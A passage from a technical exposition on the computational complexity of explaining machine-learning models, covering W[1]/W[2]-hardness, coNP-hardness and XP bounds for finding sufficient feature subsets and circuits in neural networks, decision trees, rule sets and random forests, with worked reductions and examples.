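Setting a vertex input to 0 has the same effect on the edge neurons as deleting a vertex neuron had in the circuit problem. But a circuit's size includes its edge neurons, while an input subset's size includes only the vertices, so for a clique of ten vertices the limit is ten features instead of the circuit's 57 neurons.

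This proof shows that finding a small sufficient subset is W[1]-hard in k. The network has three layers and one output neuron, its weights are all 0 or 1, and its largest bias depends only on k, so the problem stays hard even when those quantities are also limited. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a single hidden layer is enough, which tightens earlier hardness results, including those of Barceló and colleagues.

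### A network for dominating sets

A second reduction in the same paper starts from Dominating Set. Given a graph, it builds a network with four layers:

- **Input.** One neuron for each vertex.
- **AND.** One neuron for each vertex, which receives the inputs for that vertex and all its neighbours. It outputs 1 only if all of them are 1.
- **NOT.** One neuron for each vertex, which receives that vertex's AND neuron and reverses its value.
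- **Output.** An AND of all the NOT neurons.

The input to be explained is all zeros, so every AND neuron outputs 0, every NOT neuron outputs 1, and the network outputs 1. The output changes to 0 if some vertex and all its neighbours have the value 1.

Take the path 1–2–3–4–5, in which each vertex is joined to the next. Its network has 5 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 16 neurons. The AND neurons are:

- A₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
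- A₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)
- A₃ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2)
- A₄ = ReLU(x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 2)
- A₅ = ReLU(x₄ + x₅ − 1)

Each NOT neuron computes ReLU(1 − Aᵢ), and the output neuron adds the outputs of the five NOT neurons and subtracts 4. To test a subset, we keep its features at 0 and set the others to 1, since that gives the AND neurons the best chance of becoming active.

| Features fixed at 0 | Features set to 1 | Active AND neurons | Sum at the output neuron | Output |
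|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | A₁, A₅ | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | A₄, A₅ | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 | A₅ | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 |
| 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5 | none | 5 − 4 = 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4 | none | 5 − 4 = 1 | 1 |

The set {2, 4} is sufficient because each AND neuron receives x₂ or x₄, and a single 0 keeps it inactive. No single feature is sufficient, since A₁ and A₅ have no input in common. Of the ten pairs, only {1, 4}, {2, 4} and {2, 5} are sufficient. The set in the last row, {1, 3, 5}, is subset-minimal because dropping any of its features lets some AND neuron become active. A search that starts with all five features and drops 2 and then 4 therefore stops there, with one more feature than the minimum.

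The general proof follows the same steps. If k vertices form a dominating set, every AND neuron receives at least one of the corresponding inputs. Fixing those k inputs at 0 keeps all the AND neurons inactive, so the output is 1 whatever the other inputs are. For the converse, suppose fixing some k inputs at 0 forces the output to be 1. Then every AND neuron must be inactive even when all the other inputs are 1, which is possible only if each AND neuron receives one of the fixed inputs. So every vertex is in the chosen set or has a neighbour there, and the set is dominating.

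### W[2]-hardness with bounded weights and biases

Adolfi and colleagues use this second reduction to show that the problem is NP-hard and to draw conclusions about approximation, which a later section covers. Their summary of results lists the problem as W[1]-hard, based on the clique network. But the second reduction leaves k unchanged, and Dominating Set is W[2]-hard in k, so finding a small sufficient subset is also W[2]-hard. This stronger result follows from their construction, though the paper does not state it.

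W[2]-hardness is a stronger result than W[1]-hardness. A fixed-parameter algorithm for a W[2]-hard problem would put all of W[2], including W[1], in FPT. Ruling out such an algorithm therefore requires assuming only that FPT and W[2] differ, which could be true even if FPT and W[1] were equal.

The reduction's network always has four layers and one output neuron, and no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value. The biases, however, grow with the graph: an AND neuron with d inputs has bias −(d − 1), and the output neuron for a graph of |V| vertices has bias −(|V| − 1). The argument so far therefore doesn't settle whether the problem is still W[2]-hard when the biases are small, although the clique network shows that it is at least W[1]-hard.

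A smaller network, also derived here, settles this. It has one input xᵥ and one hidden neuron hᵥ for each vertex v:

- hᵥ = ReLU(1 − the sum of the inputs for v and its neighbours)
- output = 1 if 1 − (the sum of all the hidden neurons) > 0, and 0 otherwise

A hidden neuron outputs 1 if its vertex and all of that vertex's neighbours are at 0, and 0 otherwise. The network therefore outputs 1 exactly when the vertices at 1 form a dominating set. The input to be explained is now all ones. If we fix some vertices at 1 and set the rest to 0, the output stays at 1 exactly when the fixed vertices dominate the graph, so the sufficient subsets are again the dominating sets.

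For the five-vertex path, this network has 11 neurons. When only vertices 2 and 4 are set to 1, every hidden neuron outputs 0 and the final sum is 1. When only vertex 3 is set to 1, the hidden neurons for vertices 1 and 5 each output 1, and the final sum is 1 − 2 = −1.

This network has one hidden layer, its weights are all 0 or −1, and no bias exceeds 1. (If a sum of exactly zero gave output 1, the output neuron's bias would have to be 0.) The problem is therefore W[2]-hard when parameterized by the explanation size, the number of layers, the number of output neurons, the largest weight and the largest bias together. The clique network gives W[1]-hardness for the same five parameters. Only the number of inputs, the network's width and its total number of neurons grow with the graph.

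### Why one run is enough to check a subset

A single run of each of these networks is enough to decide whether a subset is sufficient, even though the free features may have billions of possible settings, because the networks are monotone. Raising an input of a monotone model from 0 to 1 never changes its output from 1 to 0. The clique network is monotone because none of its weights are negative. The 11-neuron network is monotone because a dominating set is still dominating after a vertex is added.

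The 16-neuron network does the opposite, since raising an input can only lower its output. If we write yᵢ = 1 − xᵢ for each input, the network outputs 1 exactly when every vertex has a yᵢ of 1 at itself or at some neighbour, which is a monotone condition. This substitution only swaps the names of each input's two values, so it doesn't change which subsets are sufficient.

Raising a feature from 0 to 1 never lowers a monotone model's output, so one run can check whether a chosen set of k features settles the output. If the model outputs 1 on the example being explained, the test keeps the chosen features at their values in the example and sets all the others to 0. If the output is still 1, it is 1 for every setting of the other features, since any other setting only raises some of them. If the example's output is 0, the test sets the other features to 1 instead. This one run replaces up to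 2^(n−k) runs, where n is the number of features. The subset problem for monotone networks is therefore in XP, because an algorithm can try every set of k features and run the network once for each.

Knowing that a model is monotone therefore makes it easy to check whether a subset is sufficient, but finding a small one remains W[2]-hard. In 2025 Ordyniak and colleagues proved a general version of this for other kinds of model. They take a collection of sets of features and define a function that outputs 1 when all the features in at least one set are 1. This function is monotone, and it outputs 0 on the all-zero example. To guarantee that output, at least one feature in every set must be fixed at 0, so the sufficient subsets for this example are the hitting sets.

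Finding a small sufficient subset is therefore W[2]-hard for any type of model that can express such functions compactly. Lists of if-then rules are one such type, because each set in the collection can become the condition of a single rule. Checking whether a subset is sufficient can also be hard for rule lists in general, but it is easy for the monotone ones in this proof.

### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, follows the branch for that feature's value, and gives its answer at the leaf it reaches. People often regard such trees as the standard example of an interpretable model. We can also easily check whether a subset of features is sufficient by deleting every branch that contradicts their fixed values and seeing whether all the remaining leaves give the same answer. This takes polynomial time even if the tree is not monotone.

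The first section's example network outputs 1 when x₁ is 1 or when x₂ and x₃ are both 1. A small tree computes the same function. It tests x₁ and answers 1 if x₁ = 1. Otherwise it tests x₂ and answers 0 if x₂ = 0, and if x₂ = 1 it tests x₃ and answers with that value. Two leaves give the answer 0:

| Path to a leaf with answer 0 | Tests that (1, 1, 1) would answer differently |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | x₁, x₂ |
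| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 | x₁, x₃ |

To force the output 1 for the example (1, 1, 1), a subset has to block both paths, and it blocks a path by fixing a feature on which that path and the example disagree. The sufficient subsets are therefore the hitting sets of {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. The set {x₁} is the smallest, and {x₂, x₃} is also subset-minimal, as in the first section. The same translation works for any tree in which no path tests a feature twice. It gives one set for each leaf with the opposite answer, so the Hitting Set problem is never larger than the tree. (The translation is a derivation, though a simple one.)

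The sets also show why it is easy to find a smallest *contrastive explanation* for a tree, meaning a smallest set of features whose values one could change to get a different output. It is the smallest of the sets, here two features, and we can find it by looking at each leaf once. Barceló and colleagues proved that this problem has a polynomial-time algorithm for trees. A smallest sufficient subset is harder to find because it must include at least one feature from every set.

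Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient subset of at most k features is both NP-hard and W[2]-hard for decision trees. Given any collection of sets, they build a tree that outputs 1 only when the set of features equal to 1 is in the collection. If the collection contains, for each vertex of a five-vertex path, the set of that vertex and its neighbours, these inputs are 11000, 11100, 01110, 00111 and 00011. The all-zero input has output 0. Fixing x₂ and x₄ at 0 rules out all five inputs, so these two features are sufficient for that output, while fixing only x₃ at 0 leaves 11000 and 00011. The tree has at most 2 · |E| · |F| + 1 nodes, where |E| is the number of inputs with output 1 and |F| is the number of features, so it has at most 51 nodes here.

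The hardness holds even for ordered trees, which test the features in the same order on every path. Ordyniak and colleagues call this surprising, because ordered trees are much more restricted than general trees. Finding a minimum sufficient subset is also NP-hard for monotone trees. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) note in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that Barceló and colleagues' original NP-hardness proof uses only a monotone tree.

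Because checking a subset is easy, brute force again puts the problem in XP.

### Explaining a class without an example

The global explanations that Ordyniak and colleagues study are not tied to any particular example, so the search must choose values as well as features. This multiplies the number of candidates by at most 2^k, so the problem for trees remains in XP.

For global explanations, however, the paper proves only W[1]-hardness. The same holds for global contrastive explanations, which are partial assignments that rule a class out. The paper's overview lists W[1]-hardness for local and global explanations together, as a bound that covers both, so one has to go to the individual theorems to see that the local problem is W[2]-hard:

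| Explanation of at most k features, for a single decision tree | Hardness in k | In XP? |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient subset for one example | W[2]-hard | yes |
| Partial assignment that forces a class | W[1]-hard | yes |
| Partial assignment that rules out a class | W[1]-hard | yes |
| Smallest change to one example that alters the output | none, solvable in polynomial time | yes |

The proof for global explanations starts from a version of Clique in which the vertices are divided into k groups, with no edges within a group, and the clique must contain one vertex from each group. Each vertex has a corresponding feature. For each pair of groups, a small subtree checks whether the explanation includes a vertex from the first group and one of its neighbours from the second. The explanation must force the answer 0 in all k(k−1)/2 subtrees, and k features can do this only if their vertices form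 a clique.

If a tree simply joined these subtrees together, an explanation could fix one of the connecting features near the top and cut off many of the subtrees without satisfying them. To prevent this, Ordyniak and colleagues place 2^k copies of the whole collection under a binary tree of depth k. If an explanation fixes j of the features in this upper tree, at least 2^(k−j) copies remain reachable. Its other k − j features are too few to interfere with the connections in all of those copies, so at least one copy is intact and the explanation has to satisfy every subtree in it.

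For k = 10 this makes 1,024 copies of 45 subtrees, or 46,080 subtrees. A parameterized reduction may increase the problem's size by a factor like 2^k, which depends only on k, but a polynomial-time reduction may not, because k can grow with the graph. The proof therefore shows that the problem is W[1]-hard without showing that it is NP-hard, which the paper describes as rare among natural problems. It is still unclear whether the global problem is NP-hard for trees, but the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless FPT = W[1], since the reduction would turn such an algorithm into a fixed-parameter algorithm for Clique.

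### Subsets that are sufficient with high probability

A subset is not sufficient if even one setting of the free features changes the output, and many researchers find this too strict. Arenas and colleagues study a looser requirement. They set each free feature to 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, and require the output to stay the same with probability at least δ. When δ = 1, this is ordinary sufficiency.

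They prove that, for every fixed δ with 0 < δ ≤ 1, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimum subset of this kind for decision trees unless P = NP. For δ below 1, the proof places copies of a hard tree inside a larger one, so that a random input reaches a copy with probability very close to δ and otherwise almost always ends at a leaf with the wrong answer. The total probability of the right answer can then reach δ only if the subset forces that answer inside the copies. An extra chain of tests makes up for the small rounding error in δ. In the example being explained, the added features have values that give no useful advantage when fixed.

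According to Arenas and colleagues, the probabilistic problem is W[2]-hard in the size limit k because a chain of reductions leads to it from Set Cover, which is Hitting Set with the roles of elements and sets exchanged. The value of k stays the same throughout the chain.

The looser requirement also means that adding a feature to a sufficient set can make it insufficient, which cannot happen with ordinary sufficiency. One of their examples is a tree with three features that outputs 0 when exactly two of them are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1), fixing nothing gives the right answer with probability 5/8. Fixing any one or two features lowers this to 1/2, and fixing all three raises it to 1. With δ = 5/8, a search that starts from all three features and removes one at a time stops immediately, even though the empty set meets the requirement.

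In 2022 Arenas and colleagues wrote that it was "fully open" whether the probabilistic problem belongs to any parameterized class. The 2025 analysis by Ordyniak and colleagues covers only explanations that allow no exceptions, so it does not answer this question.

We can derive an upper bound because the probability can be computed on a tree in polynomial time. If the fixed values allow a leaf, a random input reaches it with probability 1/2^r, where r is the number of free features on its path. We add up these probabilities over the leaves with the right answer. Doing this for every subset of at most k features solves the problem, which is therefore in XP.

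The derivation also shows that the probabilistic problem is in W[P], a class between the numbered W classes and XP. W[P] is defined the same way as the numbered classes, except that the logic circuit may have any number of layers of large gates. Any polynomial-time check can be written as such a circuit, with one input for each feature the subset might include. Ordinary sufficiency on a tree is in W[2] because it translates into Hitting Set with the same k. This translation fails for δ below 1, since a subset no longer has to block every leaf with the wrong answer, and the derivation does not settle whether the probabilistic problem is also in W[2].

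## What if merely checking an explanation is already hard?

Checking a subset for a monotone network takes one run because the free features have a known worst setting. In a general network, any combination of their values could be the worst. The claim that five of a hundred binary features determine the output covers 2^95 inputs, and no known method tests such claims quickly on every network. Limiting explanation size doesn't help, since a smaller explanation leaves more features free.

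### Explanations of size zero

The extreme case is k = 0. The only candidate is then the empty set, which is sufficient if the output stays the same whatever the inputs are, or in other words if the network is constant. There is nothing to choose, but the question is still coNP-hard, because a network can encode a logical formula. Take

(x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₂).

Each bracketed part is called a clause. The following network, constructed here for illustration, has one hidden neuron per clause, which outputs 1 exactly when that clause is false:

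- v₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
- v₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- v₃ = ReLU(x₂)
- output = 1 if 1 − (v₁ + v₂ + v₃) > 0, and 0 otherwise

| x₁, x₂ | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | Sum at the output neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No input satisfies every clause, so the network always outputs 0. If we delete the third clause and its neuron, the output becomes 1 whenever x₂ = 1, so the empty set is no longer sufficient.

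The same construction works for any formula made of clauses. We run the network on the all-zero input. If it outputs 1, that input satisfies the formula. If it outputs 0, the empty set is sufficient for this output exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable (SAT) is NP-complete, so deciding whether it is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete. The problem stays hard when every clause has at most three variables. The network then has one hidden layer, weights of 0, 1 or −1, and biases of at most 2 in absolute value, so checking is hard even for shallow networks with simple weights.

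Barceló and colleagues prove that checking a given subset is coNP-complete, using their general conversion of Boolean circuits into MLPs. The problem is this hard even when the subset is empty, which is the case their proof uses.

This hardness depends on the hidden layer. A perceptron, which has no hidden layer, adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, so we can use each free feature's weight to find its worst value independently of the other features. Barceló and colleagues show that both checking a subset and finding a minimum one take polynomial time for perceptrons. To find a minimum subset, we rank the features by how much each one's current value supports the output, then fix them in that order until no setting of the rest can change the output.

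### Why fixing k no longer helps

The problem is coNP-hard even when k = 0, so it is para-coNP-hard, and it is not in XP unless P = NP. An XP algorithm would take time n^f(0) when k = 0, so it would decide in polynomial time whether a formula is unsatisfiable.

Trying every subset of k features takes polynomial time for decision trees and monotone networks when k is fixed. For general networks there are still about n^k subsets, but checking each one is hard. With 50 binary features and k = 0, the only subset is the empty one, and checking it by running the network on all 2^50 inputs takes 13 days at a billion runs per second. With 100 features it takes about 4 × 10^13 years.

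One might object that k = 0 is a technicality, since nobody asks for an explanation of a constant network. But the problem is just as hard for every other fixed k, as the following derivation shows. Add k new inputs y₁, …, yₖ to the formula network, and replace its output neuron with two neurons:

- s = ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause neurons)
- output = 1 if y₁ + … + yₖ − (k − 1) − s > 0, and 0 otherwise

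The neuron s outputs 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise, so the network outputs 1 exactly when every y is 1 and the formula is false. In the example to be explained, every y is 1 and every x is 0, and we can assume that this setting of the x's makes the formula false. Changing any y to 0 changes the output, so every sufficient subset must include all k of the y features. Those k features are enough only if no setting of the x's satisfies the formula. Checking that they are enough is therefore coNP-hard, even though the network is not constant and its explanation contains k features that affect the output.

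For each fixed k the problem is also no harder than coNP. To prove that no subset of k features is sufficient, one can list a counterexample for each of the roughly n^k subsets, which is a polynomial number of counterexamples. (This is a derivation too.)

### When k is part of the input

If k can grow with the network, such a list becomes exponentially long. Deciding whether *some* choice of features works for *every* setting of the others then combines two hard tasks. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, provided a computer can quickly check any one choice against any one setting. Σ₂ᵖ contains both NP and coNP, and theorists believe it is larger than either. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient subset of at most k features is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for MLPs.

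Their proof starts from a problem called Shortest Implicant Core, which Umans had shown to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. It uses formulas that are an OR of terms, where each term is an AND of variables or their negations. An implicant is a partial setting of the variables that makes such a formula true whatever the other variables are, so it is a sufficient subset for the output 1. The problem is to decide whether at most k of the variables or negations in one given term, called the core, already form an implicant.

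A direct translation into a network fails because the explanation might use variables from outside the core. Suppose the formula is (NOT x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₂), the core is x₁ AND x₂, and k = 1. Neither x₁ = 1 nor x₂ = 1 is an implicant, so the answer is "no". But for the example (1, 1, 0), the feature x₃ is sufficient on its own, so the answer for a network that computes this formula would be "yes".

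Barceló and colleagues prevent this by making k + 1 copies of every variable outside the core and requiring the formula to hold for each set of copies. With two copies of x₃, the formula becomes

((NOT x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₂)) AND ((NOT x₃′) OR (x₁ AND x₂)).

Fixing x₃ at 0 now satisfies only the first half, and no single feature is sufficient. In general, an explanation with at most k features must leave out at least one whole set of copies. Its core features alone must then make the part of the formula that uses those copies true, so they form an implicant of the original formula.

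### Rules that overlap

The same difficulty arises for models that people usually consider easy to read. A *decision set* consists of rules that all give the same answer, along with a default answer for examples to which no rule applies. A *decision list* is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the answer. The formula network above corresponds to this decision set:

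- If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, answer 1.
- If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, answer 1.
- If x₂ = 1, answer 1.
- Otherwise, answer 0.

Each rule describes one way to make a clause false. Since every input makes some clause false, no input reaches the default, and the model always outputs 1. Deciding whether any input reaches the default of a decision set is therefore as hard as SAT. Ordyniak and colleagues use this idea to prove that finding a sufficient subset of at most k features is coNP-hard for decision sets and decision lists, even when k = 0 and no rule has more than three conditions.

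In a decision tree, by contrast, every input follows exactly one path, so one can check each leaf separately. The rules of a decision set overlap, so one must check whether together they cover every input. Ordyniak and colleagues conclude that decision sets are harder to explain than trees, although their simple rules may make them seem appealing. Even finding a subset-minimal explanation is coNP-hard for decision sets, because it reveals whether the model is constant. A constant model has only one such explanation, the empty set.

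The paper bases most of its hardness proofs on what it calls the *homogeneous model* question, which is whether a given model classifies any example differently from the all-zero example. If it doesn't, the model is constant and the empty set is a sufficient subset. Proving that this question is hard for a type of model therefore also proves hardness for sufficient subsets and for partial assignments that force a class or rule it out.

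The paper proves that the question is hard by looking at what a type of model can express. It calls a type *set-modelling* if, for any collection of sets of features, one can quickly build a model that picks out the examples whose features equal to 1 are exactly the members of one of the sets. A type is *subset-modelling* if, for any such collection, one can quickly build a model that picks out the examples whose features equal to 1 include every member of at least one set. Decision trees are set-modelling and rule lists are subset-modelling, and the Hitting Set proofs for both relied on these abilities. For models that vote, a much weaker ability is enough to prove hardness.

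### Trees that vote

A random forest outputs the majority answer of a collection of decision trees. Checking a sufficient subset is easy for one tree, but Ordyniak and colleagues prove that it is coNP-hard for a forest, even if no tree has more than five nodes. The proof only uses trees that test whether two particular features are both 1, and five nodes are enough for that.

The proof encodes Clique, but here the size of the clique, written q, has nothing to do with the size of the explanation, which is 0. The forest has one feature for each of the graph's n vertices and three kinds of tree:

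- **Pair trees.** For each pair of vertices *not* joined by an edge, n identical trees vote 0 if both features are 1, and vote 1 otherwise.
- **Vertex trees.** For each vertex, one tree votes 1 if that vertex's feature is 1.
- **Constant trees.** These always vote 0, and their number sets how many other votes a majority needs.

The four-vertex graph from the earlier sections has edges 12, 13, 23 and 34, so its unjoined pairs are 14 and 24. The forest therefore has eight pair trees and four vertex trees.

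| Features equal to 1 | Pair trees voting 1 | Vertex trees voting 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

For q = 3, the construction adds nine constant trees. The forest then has 21 trees, a majority is 11, and the clique {1, 2, 3} reaches it. For q = 4, it adds eleven constant trees and a majority is 12. No input gets that many votes, because the graph has no clique of four vertices. This forest is constant, and the empty set explains every one of its outputs. In general, an input that includes an unjoined pair loses at least n votes, and the vertex trees can never make up for that. The forest is therefore constant exactly when the graph has no clique of size q. (The overview in the 2025 version describes this result as W[1]-hardness, but its theorem and the 2024 conference version both give coNP-hardness,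 which is what the construction proves.)

This forest needs many trees. A second construction uses only q(q − 1) − 1 trees, but they are larger. About half of them each check one pair of vertex groups for two joined vertices, and the rest always vote 0, so an input gets a majority of 1 votes only if all the checks succeed. Ordyniak and colleagues conclude that the problem is co-W[1]-hard in the number of trees, even when the explanation size is constant, which means it is at least as hard as confirming that a graph has no clique of q vertices.

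A forest with a fixed number of trees can at least be turned into a single tree in polynomial time. One attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, repeats this with each remaining tree, and labels each final leaf by majority vote. Checking a subset is easy on the combined tree. Three trees with 50 leaves each give at most 125,000 leaves, but ten give up to about 10^17, so the method soon becomes impractical as the number of trees grows.

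Ensembles of decision sets or lists are also hard to explain, even if each member has only a default and a single rule with two conditions.

### The smallest change is easier to check

Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding a contrastive explanation (a set of features one could change to alter the output) with at most k features is in XP for any model that runs in polynomial time. This includes neural networks, rule lists and forests.

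The proof relies on the fact that if A is a smallest contrastive set, any setting of its features that changes the output must change all of them. Otherwise, the features it does change would form a smaller contrastive set. With binary features there is only one way to change them all, so one run is enough to test A. The algorithm flips each set of up to k features in turn and runs the model each time.

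For a network with 100 inputs and k = 5, this takes about 79 million runs. Confirming that a single subset of five features is sufficient by running the network on every setting of the other 95 takes 2^95 runs, or about 4 × 10^28.

The difference comes from the logical form of the two questions. A contrastive explanation is a set of features for which *some* new setting changes the output, so one search can look for both the set and the setting. A subset is sufficient if *every* setting of the other features leaves the output unchanged. Limiting k also limits how far from the original example we must search for a contrastive explanation, but it doesn't limit the settings under which a sufficient subset must preserve the output.

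In the formula network, for example, a contrastive explanation for the all-zero input is a satisfying assignment with at most k ones. Deciding whether one exists would be SAT if the number of ones were unlimited. The limit puts the problem in XP, though it can still be hard to solve much faster. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the problem is W[2]-hard for decision sets and lists and W[1]-hard for forests of small trees. It becomes fixed-parameter tractable for a single rule list if the rules are also short.

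### Checking circuits

Checking a local circuit takes one run, but a global circuit has to agree with the network on every input. Whether this brings back the difficulty of checking constancy depends on how one counts the circuit's neurons. The following argument is derived from the definition that Adolfi and colleagues use.

The input and output neurons always count towards the limit u, so if the network has u or more input neurons, no circuit fits within the limit and the answer is "no". Otherwise there are fewer than 2^u possible inputs, and one can check a circuit by running it and the network on each of them, which takes fixed-parameter time. Checking every set of at most u neurons this way puts the global problem in XP, alongside the local one.

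This helps only when a network has few inputs. A network with 12 binary inputs has 4,096 possible combinations of input values, which a computer can run through in moments. A network that reads images of 28 by 28 black or white pixels has 784 inputs, so no circuit qualifies unless u is at least 785, and the bound on the number of runs is then too large to be useful. Checking is tractable in u only because the definition rules out small global circuits in networks with many inputs.

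If a circuit could drop input neurons, or if they did not count towards u, checking would be coNP-hard again. The proof uses the formula network with the neuron s from earlier, where the output neuron gives 1 if s > 0 and 0 otherwise. When the output neuron runs alone, its sum is 0, so it outputs 0. With u = 1, this neuron is the only possible circuit, and it agrees with the network on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The global problem would then be para-coNP-hard in u, as the subset problem is in k.

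### Would a SAT solver rescue the search?

SAT is NP-complete, but programs called SAT solvers often solve large practical instances of it. They are well suited to checking one subset of features. We write the network as a formula, and the solver searches for a setting of the free features that changes the output. If no such setting exists, the subset is sufficient.

This removes the difficulty of checking a subset but not of choosing one. For 100 features and k = 3, there are 161,700 subsets, each of which might need its own call to the solver. Smaller subsets need no separate calls, because adding features to a sufficient subset keeps it sufficient. For k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 subsets. For a decision tree, checking is easy, so the whole problem is in NP and translates into a single SAT instance, which lets the solver choose the subset as well. For a general network, the choosing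 and the checking are nested, and a SAT instance can express only one of them.

Ronald de Haan and Stefan Szeider developed a theory for problems like this. Their paper *Parameterized Complexity Classes Beyond Para-NP* (2017) points out that many problems in artificial intelligence lie at Σ₂ᵖ or higher, where polynomial-time translations into SAT are believed impossible. A translation that runs in fixed-parameter time might still exist, in which case a small parameter makes up for the extra level of difficulty. *On Kernelization with Access to NP-Oracles* (2025) credits them with defining the class FPT^NP, which contains the problems that a fixed-parameter algorithm can solve using a solver for an NP-complete problem. Calling a SAT solver on all n^k subsets does not meet this definition, because the number of calls has k in the exponent of n.

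For problems that seem to resist such translations, they introduced further classes. *Parameterized complexity in the polynomial hierarchy* (de Haan, 2016) places these between the first and second levels of that hierarchy, that is, between NP and coNP on one side and Σ₂ᵖ on the other. The relevant one here is ∃^k∀^*. Its standard problem is to decide, given a formula with two groups of variables, whether one can set exactly k variables in the first group to 1, and the rest of that group to 0, so that the formula is true for every setting of the second group. As with sufficient subsets, k limits the choice of variables in the first group but not the check over all settings of the second.

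*The Parameterized Complexity of Reasoning Problems Beyond NP* (2013) proves that Shortest Implicant Core is complete for this class when the parameter is the size k of the implicant. The problem is also complete when the parameter is the number of parts one may leave out, so knowing that the smallest explanation is almost as large as the original does not help.

The first of these results carries over to neural networks, although this step is a derivation. The reduction by Barceló and colleagues from Shortest Implicant Core leaves k unchanged, so finding a sufficient subset of at most k features is ∃^k∀^*-hard for MLPs. The problem is also in this class, because one can write "the output stays the same" as a formula whose first group of variables selects the features and whose second group sets the others.

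A fixed-parameter translation into a single SAT instance therefore looks unlikely. If a "yes" always became a satisfiable formula, the case k = 0 would show that NP and coNP are equal, which few theorists believe. If a "yes" always became an unsatisfiable formula, the translation would turn the existence of a small dominating set into a claim of unsatisfiability, and nobody knows how to do that in fixed-parameter time. *A Compendium of Parameterized Problems at Higher Levels of the Polynomial Hierarchy* (de Haan and Szeider, 2019) lists problems at this level, sorted by whether they have a fixed-parameter translation into SAT.

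A SAT solver can still help with some para-coNP-hard problems. A related example is deciding whether an OR of terms has an equivalent formula of the same kind with size k. According to the 2013 paper, this is para-coNP-hard, but a fixed-parameter algorithm can solve it with k + 1 SAT calls. One way to do this relies on the fact that an equivalent formula must contain every variable that can affect the result. The algorithm can use each call to look for one more such variable, and if it finds more than k, the answer is "no". Otherwise, it can try all the small formulas over the variables it found. An explanation of one output, however, can leave out variables that matter to the model, so even after a solver identifies those variables, the search still has to choose among them.

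The table lists how hard it is to check one candidate explanation and how hard it is to find a small one, with explanation size as the parameter. Entries marked with an asterisk are derivations.

| Model and explanation | Checking one candidate | Finding one of bounded size |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, sufficient subset | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree, sufficient subset | polynomial | W[2]-hard, in XP |
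| Monotone network, sufficient subset | one run | W[2]-hard, in XP* |
| Decision set or list, sufficient subset | coNP-hard | para-coNP-hard |
| Forest of voting trees, sufficient subset | coNP-hard | para-coNP-hard |
| MLP, sufficient subset | coNP-complete | para-coNP-hard, ∃^k∀^*-complete* |
| Decision set or list, smallest change | one run | W[2]-hard, in XP |
| MLP, local circuit | one run | W[1]-hard, in XP |
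| MLP, global circuit, inputs counted | fewer than 2^u pairs of runs* | W[1]-hard, in XP* |
| MLP, global circuit, inputs not counted | coNP-hard* | para-coNP-hard* |

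## How hard are these problems exactly, and how far can brute force be improved?

W[1]-hardness and W[2]-hardness are lower bounds, so a problem with either may be harder still. Finding a small local circuit is exactly as hard as Clique, at least when the network's weights are not enormous. Finding a few inputs that settle the output, or a few neurons to alter while the rest of the network keeps running, is harder because more of the network still matters once the choice has been made. A circuit runs alone, so its output depends only on the u chosen neurons and the weights among them. A subset of inputs has to settle the output whatever values the other inputs take, and altered neurons affect everything downstream of them.

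### Guess late, check quickly

Chen, Flum and Grohe (2005), in *Machine-based methods in parameterized complexity theory*, made this difference precise with a machine. It is an ordinary computer with one extra instruction, GUESS, which stores any whole number up to a given limit. The machine accepts an input if some series of guesses leads it to answer "yes". In the form given by Majdoddin (2018), in *Uniform CSP Parameterized by Solution Size is in W[1]*, their theorem says that a problem is in W[1] exactly when such a machine solves it under three conditions:

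- It takes at most f(k) · p(n) steps, where p is a polynomial.
- No number it stores exceeds a bound of the same form.
- All its guesses fall within the last q(k) steps, where q depends only on k.

The machine can therefore spend a long time preparing tables, but once it starts guessing, its remaining time depends only on k. This is enough for Clique, because the machine can store the graph as a table, guess k vertices and look up the k(k−1)/2 pairs among them. The same approach fails for Dominating Set, because after guessing k vertices the machine would have to check that every other vertex has a chosen neighbour.

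However, a problem can impose a condition on every vertex and still be in W[1]. Perfect Code asks for k vertices such that every vertex of the graph, taken together with its neighbours, includes exactly one of the k. Majdoddin recounts that this problem was conjectured to be either W[2]-complete or intermediate between W[1] and W[2], until Cesati proved that it is in W[1]. If each chosen vertex is grouped with its neighbours, the k vertices form a perfect code exactly when the k groups do not overlap and their sizes add up to the number of vertices in the graph. The machine can tabulate the sizes and the overlapping pairs in advance, so the final check takes about k² look-ups.

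In Dominating Set the groups may overlap, and the number of vertices they cover together depends on overlaps among as many as k groups. A table of all those overlaps would have about n^k entries. Showing that the circuit problem is in W[1] therefore requires a construction, because the observation that a circuit runs alone is not enough.

### Small circuits are exactly as hard as cliques

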